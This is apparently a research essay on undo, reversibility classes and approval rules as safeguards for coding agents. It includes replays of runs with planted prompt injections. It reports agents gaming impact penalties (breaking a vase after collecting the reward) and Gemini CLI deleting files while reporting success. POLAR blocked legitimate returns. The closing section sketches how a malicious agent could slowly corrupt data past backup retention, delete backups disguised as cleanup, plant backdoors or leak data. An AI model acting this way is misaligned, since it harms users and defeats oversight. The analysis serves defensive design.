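The researchers tested the penalties in small grid worlds. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can return to the starting state. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline for relative reachability, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop him from eating it. An agent with the same incentive in a shared repository might try to prevent a colleague from deleting her own file.

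Comparing the current state with a world in which the agent never acted causes a different problem. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the belt. It collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt so that it would break, just as it would have if the agent had never acted. The researchers avoided both problems by comparing each state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

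The exact calculation is impractical for real software. It requires knowing whether each state can be reached from every other, and a folder of 100 files, each of which may or may not exist, already has about 10³⁰ states. In a related approach, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a second policy to reset the environment and blocks any action that this policy predicts it can't undo.

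### Labels for 536 tools

For coding agents, it is more practical to label each tool in advance with what its effects are and how to undo them. Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), lists four yes-or-no hints that a tool's maker can supply:

- whether the tool only reads (default no)
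- whether it can destroy something (default yes)
- whether repeating the same call has no further effect (default no)
- whether it deals with an open-ended outside world (default yes)

The defaults are cautious, but none of the hints specifies an undo step, who may use it or how long it works. The hints may also be wrong. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* warns that programs should never base decisions on hints from untrusted servers.

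Waghmare and Sufi published a more detailed scheme in November 2026. It has five levels, called Reversibility Classes, and uses the three requirements for exact restoration as the test for R1.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Example from their registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | Show the staged changes in git |
| R1, restorable | A full record exists, the agent may write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user | Make a git commit |
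| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Unstage files in git |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can take back the effect or compensate for it | Never act without explicit permission | Change rows in a database |

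A call's class can depend on its arguments as well as on the tool. Unknown tools count as R4. A team can lower a tool's class to R1 by saving a copy of the earlier state before the call runs. If the copy hasn't succeeded by then, the original class applies. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a call that discloses information.

Their registry classifies 536 tools on 20 MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents): 333 as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are therefore labeled irreversible. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, because the registry counts available tools rather than how often agents use them.

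#### Labels compared with the tools' own hints

Waghmare and Sufi could compare their label with one derived from the maker's hints for 481 of the tools. The two labels differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The label derived from the hints was stricter for 85 of these and looser for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because no combination of hints translates into R2.

Disagreements between the hints and the registry matter most when they change whether the agent asks before acting. If the agent asks at R2 and above, this happens for 61 tools. It would ask about 41 of them only if it relied on the hints, and about the other 20 only if it relied on the registry. Those 20 include ten tools that their makers mark as read-only but the registry lists as irreversible.

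The registry may be wrong about these tools. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance, and all its labels are still drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. He gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter and 6 were looser. Even full agreement would have been weak evidence of accuracy, because Sufi alone was checking his own project with an AI's suggestions in front of him, and he agreed with only about half the labels.

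Agreement was worst for R1 (exactly restorable), the class that matters most to anyone who relies on undo. The review confirmed only one of the registry's 31 R1 labels and moved 15 tools to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Part of the disagreement comes from an unsettled rule about notifications. If a tool changes a record and the service automatically emails several people about it, the registry's label depends only on whether someone can restore the record. A reviewer who also counts the emails will choose a higher class.

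The classifier, which applies the rules to each call, assigned the expected class in all 738 checks. The expected classes came from the same rules, so the checks show that the classifier follows the rules, not that the rules are right. Testing the labels requires carrying out an action, running its undo step and checking the result.

### What the undo steps restored

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether declared undo steps work for files, git, a database and browser drafts. They used small invented examples chosen to probe particular claims, so the results can show that an undo step fails but not how often it would fail in real projects.

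#### Files that somebody edited later

Suppose an agent changes the tax rate near the top of a file at 10:00. At 11:00 a colleague fixes a date further down. At noon the developer notices that the tax rate is wrong and restores the copy from 9:59. This corrects the tax rate but also erases the colleague's fix.

The experiment tested three ways of restoring a text file in this situation. Each later edit appeared in four versions of the text, which differed only in characters and line endings.

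| Restore method | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the whole saved file | Exact restoration | Later work lost | Later work lost |
| Put it back only if nobody has changed the file since | Exact restoration | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Exact restoration | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one | Leaves the file alone |

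Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight examples that had any. A three-way merge compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, as it was just after, and as it is now, so it can remove the agent's changes and keep later ones. When the agent's edit and later work had changed the same line, the merge left the decision to a person.

These outcomes follow almost directly from how the methods work, and four nearly identical texts provide little more evidence than one. They still matter because many products have an undo button that restores a whole snapshot. By default, Hermes Agent's undo skips files that have changed since the agent last wrote them, which is a guard of the second kind. It protects the colleague's work but leaves the wrong tax rate in place.

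#### A reset that removes the wrong commit

The registry classes `git commit` as R1 because a soft reset to the commit before the latest one (`git reset --soft HEAD~1`) is supposed to undo it. In the simplest case, the reset did restore the branch, the staging area and the files.

It failed when a colleague had added a commit after the agent's. Suppose the agent made commit X and the colleague then made C:

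```
A ← B ← X ← C   (main)
```

The command moves `main` back one commit, to X, which removes the colleague's commit from the branch and keeps the agent's mistake. In the experiment, the colleague's file was still on disk, so its contents weren't lost. A check that the latest commit was still the agent's stopped the reset in time. Reverting X by its ID would have been a better undo step, because the ID still refers to the same commit after someone else commits.

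The reset also failed when the agent's commit had completed a merge already in progress. It restored the branch, staging area and files, but not the markers git uses to record an unfinished merge. If the developer then committed again, git would create an ordinary commit with one parent, and the history would not show that she had merged the two branches. She would have no reason to suspect this from looking at the files.

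Another git tool unstages everything, and its undo step is to stage the files again. The undo step worked when the staged and on-disk versions were identical, but when the developer had edited a file after staging it, the undo step staged the newer version instead.

#### A table that looked untouched

The database tests used SQLite, a small database system. An agent created a table, and the undo step dropped it. If nothing else had happened, dropping the table usually restored the original structure and rows exactly. With one numbering option, it left an empty internal table behind, so the registry classes the tool as R2 rather than R1.

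In another test, somebody added a row to the new table before the undo. The undo dropped the table, which erased the row but returned the database exactly to its original state. An automatic check comparing the database before and after would have reported complete success. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of an undo step must show both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work is still there. The penalty used for the agent that took the sushi had the same flaw, because it also counted the starting state as correct whatever other people had done since.

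For changes to existing rows, a transaction rollback came too late, because the tool had committed each change before it returned. A reverse update with a condition worked better. If the agent had changed a price from 20 to 25, the undo step would be:

```
UPDATE products SET price = 20 WHERE id = 7 AND price = 25;
```

This restores the old price only if the current price is still 25. If a colleague has since set it to 30, the condition matches no row and the command does nothing. It also preserves changes to other rows. The study tested changes made one after another, though, not two people writing at the same moment.

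#### Drafts in a closed browser tab

Coding agents also use browsers, for example to test a web page, and may close a tab where a user was writing. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. All three recovered the text if the page had saved every keystroke locally.

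The browsers differed in settings and test methods, so the comparison doesn't show that Safari is generally worse. But a single label for "close tab" can't be correct in every case, because the outcome depends on the page and the browser as much as on the action.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

To find out how often such labels would interrupt an agent, Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two public benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, the material the agent read contained hostile instructions planted as part of the benchmark. The other 1,209 runs were on ordinary tasks.

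The most interesting rule, the session guard, depends on what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read data, the guard classifies any later call that could send data out as R4, unless somebody has approved the destination. The researchers compared it with a simple rule that requires approval before every write.

The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of them the researchers could identify the action responsible.

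| Rule | Attack actions at which it would have asked | Requests for approval in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web reading treated as harmless | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The guard covered 11 more attack actions than the write rule, with only nine more requests in ordinary runs. That is a good trade if the result holds, but all 11 came from the decision to treat reading a web page as a possible leak. This is reasonable because an agent can put private data into the address it requests. When the researchers treated web reading as harmless, the advantage disappeared.

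So the replay is stronger evidence for watching where data goes than for classifying actions by how easily someone can undo them. The researchers had also hypothesised that the guard would interrupt ordinary work less often than the write rule, but it didn't.

They also tested whether saving copies would reduce the number of requests. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met their conditions for a private copy and so no longer required a request. But 14 of the 15 were in runs with planted instructions, so the copies avoided only one request in the ordinary runs. The benchmarks simulate work such as airline bookings, banking and telecom support, which involves few file edits. A coding agent edits files constantly, so copies would probably avoid many more requests.

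A replay can't show what would have happened after a request for approval. A refusal might have led the agent to try something else, and an approval would have let the attack through. The testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so "29 of 29" doesn't mean 29 attacks prevented. Nobody has measured whether the scheme reduces harm in real use.

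### Searching for an undo before acting

Where Reversibility Classes depend on a registry label, a system from Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, looks for a specific way back before each action. An expert first writes down, for every tool that changes something, which other action undoes it and how well. Before the agent acts, POLAR uses these rules to assemble a sequence of undo steps and scores each step from 0 to 1:

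- A step with an exact inverse gets the expert's confidence in that inverse, often 1.
- A step whose effect is reversible only under some condition gets the same score if the condition holds now, and otherwise 0.
- A step that somebody can only compensate for gets the confidence multiplied by (1 − loss), where the loss stands for a cost such as a cancellation fee.
- A step that uses up something irreplaceable or sends something outside gets 0.

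The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. Suppose an agent changes a setting, which scores 1, and rents a server, which scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855. The sequence scores 0.855, so POLAR allows it. If the agent also tries to email a customer, the sequence's score falls to 0 and POLAR blocks the email.

Scoring a sequence by its weakest step prevents several easy undo steps from hiding an impossible one, but it doesn't account for how costs add up. Ten steps that each score 0.81 pass as easily as one, even if each involves a fee. POLAR adds up the losses, but only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

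#### Results on customer-service tasks

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom requests. The average task score improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and request type. On the airline tasks, scored from 0 to 1, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, while the two strongest did worse with POLAR.

The losses were largest in retail. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from a score of 0.455 to 0.213, and POLAR blocked the model's attempts to return delivered goods 150 times. A return is hard to undo, but a shop's agent that refused returns for that reason would be failing to do its job, because customers who ask for a return want that effect.

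The search for undo steps may not have caused the airline gains either. In one test with the smaller model Qwen3-8B, the researchers let POLAR use only exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so it blocked nearly every change. The score rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system, a difference that could easily be chance. Blocking almost everything may help on this benchmark if a weak agent often makes changes it shouldn't, so the result is no evidence that finding undo steps helps.

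POLAR also never runs the undo steps it finds. Its score measures what the expert wrote down, and the git experiments show how that can mislead. An expert could reasonably declare a soft reset the exact inverse of a commit and give it a score of 1. The action would pass, but the reset would still remove the colleague's commit if she had made one in the meantime.

### Rating a task by its tools

*Revisable by Design*, by Zhai and colleagues, classifies whole tasks as well as single actions. An action can be reversible, compensable or irreversible, or it can change nothing, such as reading a file. A task's reversibility ratio, ρ, is the share of its available tools that are either reversible or change nothing. If an agent can read files, edit files, search the web, send emails and make payments, and its edits are reversible, ρ is 3/5.

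A team can calculate ρ before the agent starts and use it to help decide how much access to give the agent. But ρ counts tools, not how often the agent uses them, so its definition doesn't support Zhai and colleagues' claim that a run of *n* steps should contain at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions with an unavoidable loss if the user changes her mind. At a ratio of 0.6, that would mean at least 40 such actions in 100 steps, but an agent that edits files 98 times, sends one email and makes one payment has only two.

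The ratio is even less informative for a coding agent with a shell, because the shell is one tool that can run commands as different as reading a file, deleting a folder and pushing to a remote. An agent with a file reader, a file editor and a shell has a ratio of 1 or 2/3, depending on how one classes the shell. Waghmare and Sufi partly avoid this problem with rules that use the arguments of each call, but they don't claim to handle arbitrary scripts.

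#### Rolling back when the user changes her mind

The proposal also includes a rollback rule for when a user changes her request while the agent is working. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for everything after that point as far as it can, and continues from there. If a user planning an event switches from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent has emailed a proposal, the agent keeps its research and drafts, corrects the email and replans the rest.

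Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, mainly with the model DeepSeek-V3. A second copy of that model graded the outcomes from 1 to 5. The rule scored 3.07 on average and threw away 0.78 completed steps per run, while undoing everything and starting again scored 3.17 and threw away 11.41. For long tasks, the rule therefore discards far less completed work with little or no loss in quality.

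The evidence that rolling back improves the result is weaker. An agent that learned of the new request and carried on scored 2.78 overall, somewhat below the rollback rule. But in the breakdown by ratio, the two scored the same when every tool was reversible or harmless (3.70) and when only a quarter were (2.92). Failed undo doesn't fully explain the lower scores at the lower ratio, because an agent that knew the final request from the beginning also did worse there (3.36, compared with 3.89).

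No other person edits anything in these simulated tasks, so they don't test whether the rule would erase a colleague's later work. In a shared project, undoing everything after a chosen point could erase that work even if each action has an exact inverse.

In a separate set of runs with a scripted stand-in for the language model, the agent lost more work the later the user's revision arrived. When the revision came before any compensable or irreversible action, the agent lost no completed work under any of the methods. A developer can use this without calculating any ratio, by having the agent show her the finished code before it publishes a package or emails a customer.

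## Undo compared with tests, review and isolation

A developer who reviews an agent's code before the agent publishes a package can catch a mistake before anyone outside sees it, when there is little to undo. Most repository work has several safeguards at once, including automated tests, a sandbox, limited credentials and whatever caution the agent has learned. When the work goes well, undo may get credit that belongs to the others. Studies of agent-written code don't remove one safeguard at a time, so a comparison has to rely mostly on how each safeguard works.

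### What each safeguard stops

| Safeguard | What it stops before it takes effect | What it only reveals | What undo is worth without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Faults that a test checks for, if the tests run before merging | Faults in code that is already live | Undo still works, but often has to wait for a complaint |
| Human review | Mistakes a reader can see in the diff | Mistakes that a reader spots after merging | The same, with more bad changes to undo |
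| Sandbox | Effects outside the project, and on the network if access is off | Attempts, when the log shows a blocked command | It covers only part of what the agent can reach |
| Narrow credentials | Changes to systems the agent has no rights to, including the history and backups | Attempts, when a service refuses a request | Possibly nothing, if the agent destroys the record |
| The agent's restraint | Actions that the model recognises as harmful | Mistakes that it notices and reports | It still repairs many accidents, but there are more of them |

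Only one of the four premises behind relying on undo, that people can easily restore the recorded state, is about undo itself. Sandboxes and narrow credentials are the main ways to confine the agent's effects to recorded state and protect the record. Tests and review help people notice mistakes in time.

Tests stop some faults before anyone has to undo them. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix something. Maintainers merged 65.0% and closed 26.1% without merging. Test failures accounted for 18.1% of the closed ones, and build failures for 2.1%. Tests probably stop far more faults than this, because agents often run them and fix what fails before opening a pull request. But tests find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to check for.

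A reviewer can find a fault that no test covers. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave AI reviewers 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. The best reviewer identified, in its top five comments, 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had caught only afterwards. Overall, it identified 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. AI reviewers did much worse on one company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found yet, and those may be harder to find.

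Unlike tests and review, a sandbox limits an agent's effects without judging its code. OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in an isolated container with no network access by default. An agent there can't email a customer, rent a server or reach a production database. Nearly everything it can damage is a disposable copy of the project. Undo is easy here mainly because of the isolation. Some users turn on network access, for example to let the agent install missing packages, which brings back effects that git can't reverse. Even a perfect sandbox doesn't stop a coding mistake, such as a wrong tax rate, from reaching the project through an ordinary pull request.

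Restraint fails when the agent doesn't detect that it is doing harm. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had succeeded and moved the files one by one to a folder that didn't exist, which deleted them. It then listed the original folder, found it empty and reported that this stage of the work was complete. A more cautious model might have checked the new folder first, but caution about deletion alone would not have helped, because the agent was trying to move the files.

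### Whether people notice in time

The evidence on how quickly people notice faults supports the third premise for some mistakes and contradicts it for others. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests from coding agents for 30 days each. Within that time, 4.5% received a follow-up fix that the researchers could verify, and half of those fixes came in the first week. That is quick, but the figures exclude any fault that took more than 30 days to find.

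Studies with longer observation periods find many bugs that take a long time to fix. According to *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025), developers fix a large number of faults on the same day or within a week, but most of the rest last for months or years. *PROBE* (2026) tracked bugs already present in 17 projects on a starting date. Developers fixed 1,396 of them in the first half of the observation period and another 1,049 in the second half. The total of 2,445 is a lower bound on the number of bugs present at the start, because the data exclude bugs that nobody fixed.

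Bugs can get past good tests and careful review, and then take a long time to find. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an idle hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn as well, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic writes that the change got past several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

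This was one of three changes behind six weeks of complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Each change affected different users at different times, so the reports described very different symptoms. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar problem from the year before, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September. None of this is evidence about agent-written code in particular, but it shows that after noticing a problem, somebody still has to work out which change to undo.

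### Why a low revert rate is hard to interpret

Developers merge agent-written pull requests at fairly high rates, which one might not expect if agents often broke things. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that maintainers had merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, with rates from 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot to 82.6% for Codex. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports a rate of 83.8% for Claude Code, compared with 91.0% for human pull requests.

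A merge shows that somebody accepted the change, possibly without much checking. Half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests took less than an hour. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 79.1% of a sample of 364 merged agent pull requests had no round of reviewer feedback and revision. A rejection is also ambiguous, since only 35.7% of the 353 rejected pull requests in the same study were clear failures by the agent. Others were duplicates, tests or pull requests that nobody had followed up.

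Reverts happen after merging, so they should be more informative. The best evidence is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm had set a target of doubling output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, while the share that were reverts fell slightly. The merge rate went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, but the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

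Over the same period, the share of the firm's pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, which may have made up for some of the loss. But Yang and colleagues found AI reviewers weakest on private company code like this firm's.

#### Few faults or few faults found

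The share of changes that developers revert is the product of three rates:

revert rate = *f* × *d* × *v*

Here *f* is the share of changes that are faulty, *d* the share of those faults that people find, and *v* the share of found faults that they revert instead of repairing with a new change. Suppose a team's changes become twice as likely to be faulty, while its hurried reviewers and users find only half as large a share of the faults:

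| Per 1,000 merged changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 40 | 80 |
| Faults that people find | 20 | 20 |
| Changes that they revert | 10 | 10 |
| Faults that nobody has found | 20 | 60 |

The revert rate is 1% in both columns, although the number of undiscovered faults has tripled. The numbers are invented, and a team whose quality hadn't changed could also have a flat revert rate.

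The revert rate also falls if developers deal with faults by writing fixes instead of reverting. Agents make fixes easier to write, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the merged code also wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to it. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by an estimated factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests and 1.4 for reverts. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, which suggests that these changes were not causing a wave of repairs. He and colleagues seem right to conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that their measures miss defects and incidents and can't rule out some loss of quality.

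Agents compare worse with people when fixes are counted instead of reverts, but this measure has the same weakness. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merged pull requests as for people's. Agents' code may have more faults, or maintainers may distrust it and check it more closely. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation, because pull requests from four of the five agents it covers received more comments on average than people's did.

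How long code survives is no better a measure of faults. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that developers did not modify agents' code sooner than human code. When they did change a line, the median time since merging was about 40 days. Only about 36% of the commits that changed agents' code were bug fixes, and most of the rest added features or adapted the code to something new.

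It is unclear whether *d* is falling generally. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found less human review where there were more signs of automation. For the group it calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, although the drop was smaller among repositories that stayed active throughout. Across all AI-written pull requests, the share with a human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for other pull requests, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. A human review may also consist only of clicking "approve".

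### A fault found in ten minutes and one found after six weeks

Suppose an agent working on an online shop renames a function and misses one place that uses it. It pushes the commit at 10:00, and at 10:10 the automatic build fails. The build message identifies the commit, nobody has added anything on top of it, and customers are still using the previous version. The developer reverts it in two minutes, and her colleagues lose a few minutes waiting for a working build.

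Suppose the agent tidies up the code that saves customers' delivery notes, and the new version silently cuts notes off after 60 characters. Most notes are shorter than that, and the tests pass because they use "Leave with neighbour". Six weeks and 200 commits later, a customer complains that the courier ignored the second half of her instructions.

The developer first has to find the commit. She can use `git bisect` to repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range and discard half of it, so she needs about eight tests for 200 commits. She can do this only because she knows from the complaint what to test for.

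Reverting the commit may be harder than finding it. If a dozen of the later commits changed the same code, git may report conflicts, and she could spend an afternoon resolving them. Resetting the branch to its state before the mistake would be quick but would remove 200 commits of mostly good work. The easiest repair is probably to delete the 60-character limit in a new commit.

The data is the hardest part to restore. At 120 orders a day, the shop has taken 5,040 orders since the change. If 5% came with a long note, the program has cut 252 notes short. No backup contains their full text, because the program shortened each note before saving it. Another 60 customers already had long notes on file, and lost the ends when they updated their accounts. The full versions of these notes are still in any backup from before the change, if the shop keeps backups for more than six weeks.

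| | Failing build | Shortened notes |
|---|---|---|
| Time until somebody notices | 10 minutes | 42 days |
| Later commits to protect | 0 | 200 |
| Repairing the code | One revert | An afternoon of conflicts, or a new fix |
| Repairing the data | Nothing to repair | 60 notes from an old backup, 252 only by asking customers |
| Harm that remains | A few minutes' work | Deliveries that have already gone wrong |

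Git kept a copy of the old code in both cases. The difference in harm came almost entirely from *t*₁, the time until somebody noticed, and from what the program did to customers' data during that time. A test with a 61-character note would have prevented all of the harm if somebody had thought to write it.

### The case for undo

The best argument for undo is that nobody has to predict the error. Whoever writes a test has to know what a correct result looks like, and whoever sets up a sandbox has to decide which actions to block. Restoring a commit from before the mistake works equally well whether the agent misspelled a name or rewrote half the program. Every other safeguard misses some errors, and undo makes many of them easy to reverse.

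Undo also permits trial and error. If a bug has three plausible causes, an agent can try a fix for each on a separate branch, and the developer can keep the one that works. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of success, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the three will work. Without undo, the changes from each failed attempt would remain in the code during the next, so a sensible developer would want to be much more certain of a fix before the first attempt.

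There is some evidence that rollback helps teams in practice. Google Cloud reports that DORA, its research programme on software delivery, found that frequent use of rollback features is associated with better performance in teams that use AI. The company says that rollback "boosts" performance, but teams that roll back often may also have better tests and release software in smaller steps. Those habits make rolling back easy and could explain much of the difference.

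### The case against

Undo is useful only once somebody knows that something needs undoing. Trying three fixes on three branches helps only if a test or a person can tell which one works. In the shop, a complete history of 200 commits didn't help for six weeks because nobody knew anything was wrong. Approval prompts don't reliably remove the need to notice damage later, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

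The other main objection is that an agent with broad credentials can destroy the version history, along with any backups that the same credentials control. Tests and review provide little protection, because an agent can send a deletion request to a hosting company without changing any code. Undoing a change late can also erase the work done since, as whole-file restores did in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments.

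These objections defeat the claim that undo is the real safeguard, but undo is still an important one. If a team had to choose, it would do better to take away the agent's production password than to add another kind of checkpoint, because with that password a small mistake can become one that no checkpoint covers. If the agent already works in a sandbox on its own branch, the remaining mistakes are mostly in the code. The team would then do better to work on tests and review, which determine whether it undoes a mistake after ten minutes or six weeks.

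### Accidents and deliberate harm

So far the mistakes have been accidents, in which the agent wasn't trying to cause effects that are hard to undo. An agent that misreads a path may delete a scratch folder or the family photographs. Over many accidents, the share that people can repair depends on how common irreversible actions are in the agent's work, so figures such as Anthropic's 0.8% of tool calls are relevant.

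Version control and rollback are much less relevant if the agent is trying to do harm. An attacker may have planted instructions in something the agent reads (prompt injection), or the model itself may have acquired a harmful aim. Suppose 2 of the 100 actions open to an agent are irreversible. A mistake that is equally likely to involve any of the 100 causes lasting damage 2% of the time, but an agent that wants lasting damage can choose one of those two every time, so the risk depends on the worst action available to it rather than the average one.

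OpenAI names three possible results of a successful prompt injection against Codex, and undo helps very unevenly with them:

- Destroying data is the easiest to reverse if the team has backups that the agent can't touch. It is also the easiest to notice.
- Inserting a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in, may take only a few lines, and a developer can revert them in a minute once she finds them. By then the attacker may have copied the customer records or created a second way in.
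- Leaking the source code or customers' data is irreversible as soon as somebody outside has a copy.

A capable attacker would therefore have little reason to choose deletion, unless the aim was to cause disruption.

An agent that intends harm can also exploit the time limits on undo. If a team keeps its backups for 30 days, the agent could introduce a change that corrupts the data so slowly that it is hard to notice until the last clean backup has expired. It could also delete old backups first and make this look like routine disk cleanup. Either could happen by accident, but an agent that understands the recovery system could do both on purpose.

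The other safeguards vary in how well they work against an agent that intends harm. Its own restraint has already failed. Tests are weaker if the agent writes them, and a reviewer who is good at spotting honest mistakes may miss code written to look harmless. Sandboxes and narrow credentials depend much less on the agent's intentions, provided they have no weakness it can exploit. Without network access or a production password, the agent can't directly send customers' data anywhere. But it can still put a backdoor in a pull request, and if a person merges it, the code will run outside the sandbox with the live program's access.
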